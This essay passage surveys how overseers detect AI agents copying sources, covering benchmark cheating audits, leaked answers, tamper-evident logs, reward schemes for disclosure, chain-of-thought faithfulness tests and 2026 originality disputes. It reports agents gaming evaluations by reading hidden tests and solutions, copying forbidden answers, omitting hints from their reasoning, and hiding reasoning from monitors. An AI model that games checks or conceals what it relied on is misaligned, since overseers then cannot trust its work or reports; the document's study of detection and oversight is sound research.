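They also measured how much some of the shortcuts raised scores, by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In five cases with a suitable comparison, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the smallest difference concerns copying from a published source. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, while the others scored 0.403. Some of that gap may have other causes, since a run that finds the right paper may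 also be better in other ways. The largest difference, 1.00, came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty file.

To check the judge, people labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand.

| Label given by people | Flagged by HackDetect | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed from the source | 29 | 9 |
| Derived by the agent | 2 | 10 |
| Recalled from memory, without tools | 0 | 3 |

HackDetect flagged 31 runs, of which 29 were transcriptions, a precision of 94%. It missed nine of the 38 transcriptions, so the true number in the full audit may be higher than reported. On another benchmark, MLS-Bench, it matched all 21 human labels, including those for runs in which an agent read a hidden file but did not use it.

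The 94% depends on how common copying was in the sample. HackDetect flagged two of the 12 honest derivations, or 17%. If only one run in ten were copied, about a third of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Twelve honest runs are too few to measure the false-positive rate well, and an overseer whose agents rarely copy would need a better estimate before accusing one of copying.

Simple alarms are even less reliable by themselves. In one run on Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the filter flagged the agent for reading an environment variable, a setting stored on the machine. The judge found that this happened in a test script the agent had written itself. But the agent had also read the official solution and its hidden tests, which someone had left on the machine, and had checked that its files were identical to the official ones.

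### When a copied answer looks like a calculated one

Some tasks have answers so short that the output can't reveal copying. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 astrophysics papers. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that lie within a certain distance and meet some other conditions. The correct answer is 864,268, and an agent would submit the same number whether it analysed the catalogue or copied the answer from the paper.

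Ye and colleagues therefore remove such numbers from the papers before the agents see them. When they left the numbers in, some agents scored 15–20% higher, or more, by copying results they were supposed to calculate, even though the instructions forbade it. The agents often did this after several failed attempts at the calculation. We would expect this from Christiano's argument about effort, because copying becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder. The models are from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

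A log can show whether an agent calculated a number or copied it. One agent's log contains a program that reads the catalogue and prints 864,268, while the other agent's log contains the paper and no calculation that produces the number. Ye and colleagues report that a language model reading the logs could easily catch most of the cheating, especially guessed answers.

Agents can also find the answers online. Pang and colleagues studied this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some websites host copies of the questions with their answers, and others host records of earlier agents solving them. To detect leaks, Pang and colleagues first searched the logs for queries and web addresses connected with the benchmark. A language model then checked whether the retrieved page closely matched the question. They counted a leak only when both checks were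 positive.

They then blocked the leaks and measured accuracy again. The two middle columns cover only the questions for which the agent had found leaked material.

| Model | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those, unblocked | Accuracy on those, blocked | Fall in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
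| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |

An agent with more leaks does not necessarily depend on them more. Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less accuracy when Pang and colleagues blocked them. With the leaks blocked, it still answered 76.2% of the affected questions correctly, so in most of those cases it could find the answer another way. Agents-A1 lost about half of its correct answers on the affected questions. Repeating a run with a page blocked therefore helps show whether the agent needed that page.

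### Keeping the source out of reach

An overseer can also prevent some copying by controlling what the agent can open. If the agent works in an isolated environment with only the files it needs, the overseer doesn't have to work out afterwards whether it used a forbidden file.

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for questions about software security. An agent has to decide whether a known flaw in a library affects a project that uses the library. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, which has no copy of the answers. Shi and colleagues also delete the project's version history, since a later commit might show how the programmers dealt with the flaw.

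Deleting the local history wouldn't have stopped the OpenLibrary agent, which downloaded the history from the public repository. The task's identifier contained the hash of the commit on which the task was based. To prevent such copying, the overseer also has to block the repository or choose a task whose answer isn't public. Shi and colleagues let agents search the web, where they can read about the flaw, but the correct answers are judgements about the project that security experts made for the benchmark and didn't put online.

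AppSci-Bench gives the agent practice data while it builds its system. After the agent submits the system, the benchmark's operators run it on different data that were never in the agent's environment, so the agent can't copy the test answers into its program. For a task on making slides, the agent sees one example that doesn't come from the final test.

If the agent needs the web, the overseer can filter its searches. Pang and colleagues block known hosts of benchmark data, addresses that contain a benchmark's name, and search results that match the same rules. This works only for sources that someone has listed, so a copy on an unfamiliar blog may get through. A programmer's agent also often has good reason to read public code. Blocking all of it may make the software worse, even though the overseer can be more confident that it is original.

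In mathematics, the people who set the problems can withhold the solutions. First Proof, released in February 2026, is a set of ten questions from the research of a group of mathematicians, who had found the answers but hadn't published them. They posted encrypted answers with the questions and released the solutions about a week later. During that week, nobody could copy the mathematicians' own proofs from the web, and a model trained earlier couldn't have memorized them. The encrypted answers also let others confirm afterward that the mathematicians had the answers when they posted the questions.

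Even when mathematicians withhold their proof of a result, a similar proof may already be in print. Someone else may have published the same result under another name, or proved a lemma that contains most of the proof. An agent can draw on that paper without acknowledging it. If the mathematicians don't know the paper exists, they may think the agent's answer is new to the literature when it is only new to them.

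For ordinary work, an overseer could combine these methods by reading the full prompt before giving it to the agent, disconnecting the agent from the web, and recording what it does. If the agent then writes a story that resembles an older one, it can't have copied it from a web page, and the overseer can check whether the older story was in the prompt. If it wasn't, the remaining explanations are training and independent creation.

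### Protecting the log from changes

In Christiano's toy model, the agent couldn't edit the list of queries. To protect a real log in the same way, a developer should run the logging software outside the agent's environment, for example at the point that all the agent's web traffic passes through.

An *append-only* log is one to which people can add entries but in which they can't change old ones without others noticing. One way to build it is to chain the entries together with a hash function H:

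h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

and so on. Each hash depends on all the entries before it. Suppose a log has 200 entries and number 57 shows the agent opening an article. If someone deletes or alters that entry, h₅₇ changes, and so does every later hash up to the last one. Anyone who kept a copy of the original h₂₀₀ can detect the change by recalculating the chain.

A *digital signature* connects that final hash to a particular signer. The signer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the log and that nobody has changed it since.

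Whoever holds the signing key for a hash-chained log can write a new log, recalculate the chain and sign it. This is a problem if a developer accused of copying keeps the only record. To address it, the developer can send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals during the task. The outside party doesn't see the log's contents, but the developer can no longer replace earlier entries without causing a mismatch with the hashes already sent.

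A developer may not want to reveal the whole log, which could contain a customer's private files. A *Merkle tree* allows partial disclosure. The developer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the developer reveals that entry and one neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. Proving that the agent never opened a certain article is harder. The developer could reveal every address in the log, or could sort the addresses alphabetically before building the tree and reveal the two between which the article's address would fall. For the second method, someone would have to confirm that the whole list is in order. Even then, the agent might have read the same article at another address.

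None of this guarantees that the log was complete when the developer signed it. For example, the logging software may never have recorded what a second agent opened. A developer could also run the agent 20 times and sign only the most innocent-looking log. To prevent this, the developer would have to register each run with the outside party before it starts and account for every run afterwards.

### Content Credentials

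Content Credentials is the best-known system of signed records for media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes the standard behind it. A camera, editing program or AI service can attach a signed statement, called a *manifest*, to a file. The manifest may record which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed. It can also list *ingredients*, the earlier files used to make the new one. The manifest includes a hash of the file's contents, so if someone changes the contents without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches.

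Ingredients are the part most relevant to copying. If a designer pastes a photograph into a poster, the editing program can list the photograph as an ingredient, so viewers can see that the poster builds on earlier work. An AI service could also list an image that a user uploads.

The signature does not certify that the list is complete or that the work is original. If a user retypes a published poem or photographs someone else's painting, the software has no earlier file to list. A manifest may correctly record that a certain AI model made an image, even if the image closely imitates a picture from the training corpus. To list the training pictures that shaped the output, the service would first have to identify them, and training-data attribution can't yet do that reliably.

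An overseer can infer little from missing credentials, because many tools never add them and some websites remove them from uploaded files. The system is therefore more useful to an honest creator who wants to show how a work was made than to an overseer who suspects dishonesty. It may still help settle which of two works came first, if the signature includes a timestamp from an independent service.

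### What the agent had already learned

A log of the task can't show what a model recalled from training. HackDetect's validation included three runs in which the agent answered from memory without using any tools. Shao and colleagues treated these as outside the audit's scope, and HackDetect flagged none of them.

How often this happens depends on the model and the task. When Ye and colleagues took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess the results of the astrophysics papers, the seven models got between 1.8% and 8.3% of the answers right. Some of these may have been lucky or educated guesses, but Ye and colleagues caution that the rates aren't a strict upper limit on how much the models had memorized or otherwise picked up. On BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions correctly without opening a file or a web page, while a group of smaller open models averaged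 1.5%.

Pang and colleagues point out that a strong model may therefore begin with a likely answer and use its searches only to confirm it. The log would contain sensible queries followed by a page that supports the answer, which an overseer could easily mistake for research. Similarly, an agent might recall a theory from an essay in its training corpus, search for evidence in favour of it, and cite only the evidence. The answer would then cite every source in the log, but the essay that supplied the theory would appear in neither.

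The overseer can check by repeating the task with every tool switched off. If the agent still produces the 60-comparator network, it probably learned the network in training, and the overseer can look for further evidence with memorization tests. If it fails, the overseer has less reason to suspect that the network came from training, though a model may recall something in one run and not in the next. The agent might also name the source when it explains its reasoning, but the overseer would need grounds to believe the explanation.

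## Getting the system to reveal its own sources

When an agent recalls a story from training, a log of the task contains no trace of the source, so the overseer may have to ask the agent. In his 2016 post, Christiano considers rewarding the agent for answering. The agent responds to a task x with a work y and some extra information z, such as an annotated list of the sources it used. Its reward is

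B(x, y, z) + λ Info(x, y, z)

B is still the overseer's score for the work, but the overseer can now take the list into account. Info measures how much the overseer learns from the list, and λ sets how much that counts. Without the Info term, an agent that copied would leave out its source, because naming it lowers the score.

### How much to pay for disclosure

Suppose, as before, that the overseer gives 9 to a polished story of unknown origin and 0 to one that it knows the agent copied. Writing an original story takes the agent 3 units of effort, and copying takes 1. A full list of sources has an Info value of 10 for a copied story and 2 for an original one, which has only a few minor influences to list.

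| What the agent does | B | Info | Effort | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original story and lists its influences | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Copies a story and omits the source | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Copies a story and lists everything | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The agent does best by copying and hiding the source if λ is 0.1, and by copying and disclosing everything if λ is 2. In the second case the disclosure is honest, but the overseer wanted an original story and gets a derivative one, because derivative work has more sources to list.

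No intermediate value of λ works here either, because original work beats hidden copying only if λ is above 1 and beats disclosed copying only if λ is below 0.875. If the influences on the original story were worth 4 instead of 2, any λ between 0.5 and about 1.17 would work. But the overseer would have to know these values to choose λ, and they differ from one task to the next. A copying agent could also list harmless influences that it never used. If such a list received as much reward as an honest one, copying would receive more reward than original work whatever λ was.

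Christiano also considered training the story y and the source list z on separate objectives. The part of the agent that writes the story receives only B as its reward, and the part that lists the sources receives only Info. The listing part then loses no reward by exposing a copied story, and the writing part gains none from having more sources to list. If the writing part expects copying to be exposed, it expects −1 for copying and 6 for original work, so it should write the original story.

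Christiano wasn't satisfied with this version, which could fail in several ways. If the part that lists the sources can't detect that a passage was recited from memory, the story-writing part can still score well by reciting. Both parts may also belong to one network, in which case training one changes the other. And the overseer still has to measure Info without knowing whether the main source is missing from the list.

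OpenAI has since tried a similar separation. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes how a model such as GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and then receives a second prompt asking for a "confession". The confession covers how well the model followed its instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was uncertain about. OpenAI judges the confession only on honesty, not on the quality of the original answer.

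If a system's confession doesn't affect the reward for its answer, the system isn't penalised for admitting a shortcut, but copying doesn't become less attractive either. The judge must also be able to recognise an honest confession. It can easily check a claim about a word limit, but to check a claim that a story is original, it has to detect copying, which is the problem the overseer started with.

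### Rewarding explanations that generalise

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, proposed two other ways to deal with the dilemma. One, from *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), is to let the overseer remember what it has learned. The overseer scores each work using all the earlier explanations, before it reads the new one. The Info term rewards only information that the overseer couldn't already have worked out.

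With λ at 1 and the values above, an agent that uses a new copying trick and fully explains it gets 9 for the story and 10 for the explanation, which leaves 18 after subtracting effort. Original work earns 8. If the agent repeats the trick, the overseer recognises it and gives 0 for both the story and the explanation. Each story is a separate episode, so the agent has no reason to keep the trick secret for later. The overseer accepts one copied story but learns how to detect others like it.

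Asking the agent to explain its copying works only if the explanation covers more than one case. If the agent names a single book, the overseer learns to recognise that book, and the agent can copy another. With a million books available, it could collect the reward a million times. A better explanation would identify the collection the agent draws on and describe how it disguises what it takes. Saunders suggests that the overseer could also look for signs in the agent's computation that tend to accompany copying.

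He acknowledges that this makes explanations harder to train, because the agent gets a high reward for each type only once. An agent may also learn to copy in a certain way long before it learns to explain it, and the overseer can't detect the copying in the meantime. If nobody can explain a form of copying in general terms, the method doesn't help at all. This last limit seems serious for plagiarism, because identifying a copied work usually means naming one particular source.

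### Deterring copying that the overseer rarely detects

Saunders's other idea is to make up for a small chance of detection with a large penalty, as Jeremy Bentham recommended for criminal law in 1789. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes an agent that writes a critical analysis with the help of a large library. The overseer can't read the whole library, so it compares the analysis with some books picked at random.

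Let q be the chance that this check exposes a copied work, R the reward if it doesn't, and P the penalty if it does. The expected reward for copying is

(1 − q) × R − q × P

If the probability q of detecting copying is 1 in 1,000 and the reward R is 9, an overseer that only withholds the reward when it detects copying reduces the expected reward for copying from 9 to 8.991. Adding a penalty of 10,000 reduces it to 8.991 − 10, or about −1. Any penalty above 8,991 makes the expected reward negative, so the agent would do better to write nothing. The penalty has to grow in proportion to 1/q.

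The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The checks must include at least one that would expose the copying. A book that isn't in the library has no chance of detection, so no penalty deters copying from it.
- The overseer must recognise the plagiarism when it has the right book in front of it.
- The agent must understand how the overseer calculates the reward.
- The overseer needs to know q, or at least a value that q doesn't fall below. A low estimate still deters copying, because it leads to a larger penalty.

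A large penalty makes false accusations very damaging. In the earlier example, an original story earns the agent a reward of 6 after subtracting effort. With a penalty of 10,000, one false accusation in about 1,700 original stories would cancel that gain. Saunders describes how this could distort the agent's choice of topic. If the agent can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post, an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident. The agent may therefore choose the blog post, even if the overseer would value the Shakespeare essay more.

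A reader objected that an agent may never learn about a penalty that it almost never receives. If the overseer finds the right book less than once in a billion attempts, training may contain no punishments, and will then produce the same agent as training without the rule. Even if q, the chance of finding the book, is 1 in 1,000, the reward for copying varies so much that the agent would need roughly 100,000 copied stories to estimate the average reward to within 1. With q at 1 in a billion and a penalty of 10 billion, it would need about 100 billion stories. In the oracle toy model, where a random guess finds the source about once in 10^24 attempts, the agent would never be punished.

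An agent that could reason from the rule wouldn't need examples of punished plagiarism. The reader answered that a reinforcement learning agent gets its goals from training, so the punishments have to appear there. The overseer could add artificial examples, but the agent might then learn to avoid only the kinds of plagiarism in those examples.

Another suggestion was to improve the odds of detecting copying by watching which books the agent opens or reading parts of its memory. The same reader thought this brought the proposal close to Christiano's original one, since the overseer would again have to understand how the agent works. Detecting 1 copy in 1,000 would still be easier than detecting 9 in 10, so the penalty could be useful even if the overseer understands the agent poorly. The penalty is most useful for copying from training, because an overseer with a complete record of the books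 the agent opened could read those books.

### Planted hints and written reasoning

All these schemes would be unnecessary if agents reliably named what they had used. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and an overseer could look for sources there. To test whether this text can be trusted, researchers have added hints to multiple-choice questions. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. A hint resembles a source in the prompt, except that the experimenter has good evidence that the model relied on it.

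Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account isn't necessarily honest. When further training rewarded the use of hints, models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

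Models that haven't been trained to reason may be worse at describing what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a similar test and found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used a language model to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer, and a simpler keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer. The table shows five of the models.

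| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (judge) | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, the keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. The data don't show that, because the models were asked to answer multiple-choice questions, not to list their influences. Whatever the cause of the gap, an editor who receives only the finished story may see no acknowledgment even if the agent named the source in its reasoning.

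The percentages also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between experiments. A different method of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing models within one experiment than for estimating how often an agent will name its sources.

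The kind of hint also affected how often models acknowledged it. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it appealed to a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was about their own previous answer. An ordinary article in the prompt may be more like the professor's opinion than the stolen answer key, since nothing about it seems improper. If so, models may be less likely to mention it.

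Anthropic has written in its documentation for recent Claude models that hint tests are no longer very informative, because the models rarely use the hints, and that it has no reliable replacement. But later repetitions of the test found that newer Claude models still follow hints, although less often when the hinted answer is wrong, and that they are less likely to acknowledge a hint when it is correct. This is discouraging for plagiarism detection, because an agent usually copies a source that helps it do the task well. Several companies also show only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside overseer may miss a source that appears in the full text.

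*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the hint in the model's reasoning instead of the question. For example, planted passages tell the model to leave Einstein out of an answer where he would normally appear, giving either a plausible reason, such as the misuse of his name by pseudo-scientific groups, or an extreme one, such as a hatred of humans. The planted text affected the answers, but the models didn't disclose its influence. An agent's account of how it wrote a story may therefore leave out something that was in its reasoning.

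### When the reasoning has to show

Models can use the hints in these experiments without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests harder hints. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed to solve in ten attempts, this time with hints about the answers. The hints ranged from a plain statement of the number to a puzzle that the model had to work out first. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the hint.

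METR found 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. In only three, it plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. Another model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the answers that relied on a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. If one answer in 100 relied on a clue, about one in five of its flags would be correct.

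The conditions favoured detection in some ways. The models were from 2025, and METR used an unusual prompt to make them follow the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues without it. The results held up when METR made modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning.

METR's relaxed definition of faithful reasoning is too loose in one respect for detecting plagiarism. In one of METR's examples, a model takes a calculation from a clue but claims to have seen it in a dream. METR counts this reasoning as faithful because it includes all the steps. An overseer reading it would know that the model hadn't solved the original problem, but not where the answer came from. Under a stricter definition that required the model to mention the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues.

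Reciting a memorized paragraph is probably like using an easy clue, since a model can do it one token at a time without planning. Disguising the key idea of a proof under new terms may take several steps, which are more likely to appear in the reasoning. An overseer who reads the reasoning may therefore learn more about elaborate disguises than about simple recitation, which a matching search can detect anyway.

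### Sources that fit and sources the agent used

An agent can name real, relevant sources and still leave out the one it copied. Most citation checks test whether the cited page supports the sentence. To detect undisclosed copying, the overseer has to know whether the agent got the sentence from that page (*citation faithfulness*). An agent that searches only to confirm what it recalls cites pages that support its sentences but aren't where it got them.

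One test is to change the source and run the task again. Suppose an agent writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a local history page. The overseer changes the date on the page to 1934. If the agent still writes 1932 and cites the page, it didn't take the date from there. If it now writes 1934, it did use the page, at least in the second run. The overseer should repeat both versions several times, because an agent may give different answers to the same prompt.

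This test can miss a source when two pages contain the same information, because the agent may use the unchanged page. The overseer would have to change both. The test is also harder to apply to ideas than to dates. Changing an essay's central argument may make the essay incoherent, and the agent may ignore it because it is incoherent.

To test for omitted sources, the overseer measures each document's influence on the work, as Wang and colleagues did for papers in a prompt, and then checks whether the agent cited the most influential documents. For sources in the training data, measuring influence would require the attribution methods described earlier.

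### Looking for recall inside the model

An overseer with access to the model could examine its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it produces each token, instead of relying on what the agent writes. Activations might differ between passages the model recalls and passages it composes. A common tool for detecting such differences is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. They would record activations while the model reproduces known training passages and while it writes new ones, train the probe to separate the two groups, and test the probe on passages left out of its training.

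High accuracy on such a test could be misleading if the recalled passages are mostly famous and the new ones aren't, because the probe may have learned to detect famous or predictable text instead of recall. A fair test needs matched passages, as the membership tests did. It should also include highly predictable new passages, such as a standard letter, and memorized passages that the model reproduces with changes.

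A probe that passes this test still has limits. Models recall grammar, common plots and facts such as the capital of Poland, so signs of recall will appear in original work too. The probe also wouldn't identify the book. In their discussion of probing, Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. A model's activations may contain information about a novel even if the model didn't use that information in its answer.

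Barez and colleagues describe a wide gap between what models can do and what researchers understand of how they do it. Better tools may narrow this gap, but Christiano pointed out a deeper limit. Someone can see all of a computation and still not be able to understand it. For example, a program could store a list of hashes, compute the hash of each task it receives, and copy from a stored book if that hash is on the list, or write something original if it isn't. An overseer could read every line of the program and still not know which tasks lead to copying, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hashes. The overseer could catch this simple program by watching it handle one of those tasks, but cryptographers have ways to scramble a program so that its individual steps reveal much less.

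There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce encryption, but an overseer who punishes every visible sign of copying could teach an agent to hide its copying. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models hid reasoning in text that a human monitor couldn't interpret. An overseer can reduce this risk by using the agent's reasoning and activations only to investigate disputed works, and leaving them out of the reward. But then those checks don't give the agent an incentive to avoid copying during training, which Christiano wanted the overseer's reward to do.

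## Disputed originality in mathematics, biology, software and journalism

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew whether the agent had copied because they had planted the source themselves. In a public dispute, the accused often hold the best evidence, and outsiders may see only the finished work. The disputes below, from 2025 and 2026, also differ in who claimed originality. In some, a system copied, while in others a person misdescribed what the system had done.

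### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. By listing a problem as open, he meant only that he didn't know of a published solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

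GPT-5 didn't plagiarize here, because it returned the papers under their authors' names, and finding them was useful. The false claim came from people who took "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Anyone who checked the papers could see the mistake, so the dispute ended quickly.

Originality is harder to settle when a model writes out a proof itself. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, which the site listed as open. Mathematicians then noticed that the result follows from two older theorems, one of which Erdős had proved with Harold Davenport in 1936. The model's proof took a different route, so the older theorems are weak evidence of copying, but the result was less new than it had seemed. Terence Tao, who keeps a public list of AI contributions to these problems, separates solutions with no known predecessor from those for which someone later found one,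 so a solution can move to the second group at any time.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check can establish that a proof is correct, but not whether it is new.

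OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, objected to this description. He thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

OpenAI published little about how it produced the results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results. OpenAI disclosed the average computation, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, but not the figure for each problem. It published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Engadget says that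 OpenAI also withheld the prompts, although Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line telling the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". Unless the rest of the prompt asked for earlier work, it did little to make the model report a proof that somebody had already published.

Nobody seems to have reported an earlier proof of any of the 722 results. This is weak evidence of originality, because the release is only days old and experts need a long time to check hundreds of results against the literature. Zvi reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. Errors seem a likelier reason than prior publication, since an older proof could just as easily turn up for a manuscript with a Lean proof. Engadget says the advisory group confirmed the results, while IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds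 of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them. The second account is more consistent with OpenAI's warning that proofs without a Lean version may contain errors.

Problems with forgotten solutions could make up a larger share of the model's results than of the 4,000 problems. Suppose 80 of the problems (2%) already had a published solution that had been overlooked. If the model solved half of those but only one in twelve of the others, it would produce about 367 solutions, 40 of them (11%) to problems that had already been solved. A model could do better on such problems because it had seen the solutions in training, or because the problems were easier.

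First Proof reduced this risk by using questions whose answers the mathematicians had kept private. OpenAI's model worked on public problems, so for each result an overseer would want the full prompt, the reasoning and a list of the model's searches, as well as a literature search by someone in the field. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases, which would help separate a new argument from a restatement of a known one if the model can identify what it drew on.

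### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. It said Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study.

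One agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Its claim of novelty was about the repeats and the additional protein.

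Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years and had found the same features more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published this work, but its members had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre says they shared key findings in the process. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic used this information to train later models. He raised this as a possibility and didn't claim to have proof.

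Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, since his group hadn't published. Claude could therefore have found the system independently even if the Copenhagen group found it first.

Two careful searches that reach the same repeats in the viruses' DNA will describe the same thing, so the resemblance between the findings can't establish whether copying occurred. The agents had more freedom in choosing where to look, because they narrowed more than 200,000 genes to 20 candidates, but a search for oddities should pick out an unusual series of repeats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes independent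 discovery somewhat more plausible.

Several records could provide better evidence. With the group's permission, an auditor could search Anthropic's training data for distinctive sentences from the Copenhagen drafts. Because the drafts are unpublished, a match would be unlikely to have come from a copy on the web. If the search found nothing, the findings might still have entered training in summarized form. The auditor could also use logs of who had opened the group's chats to check the claim that the laboratory's staff couldn't see them, and read the agents' prompts, which Anthropic's scientists didn't describe precisely, to see whether anyone had pointed the agents towards this system.

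Anthropic could also repeat the search with a Claude model trained before the Copenhagen group shared its findings. If the older model also found the repeats, the later model wouldn't have needed the group's chats to find them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be less capable.

A similar worry has come up in mathematics. The Irish Times reports that after OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician noted that he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. Researchers who discuss unpublished work with a commercial model usually cannot check what happens to it afterwards. The enzyme dispute was still unresolved when Hunt (2026) reported on it on 8 October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

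### The chardet rewrite

The Python library chardet detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 as a port of Mozilla's code, under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. On 2 March 2026, Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than 12 years, released version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence. He described it as a ground-up rewrite, made with Claude.

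Two days later, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had "ample exposure" to the original code. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Blanchard's reply, in which he agreed that this was not a traditional clean room. He argued that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he could show independence by measuring the result. The dispute was over whether the new code derived from the old. Nobody was hiding the older library, since the new version had the same name and replaced it.

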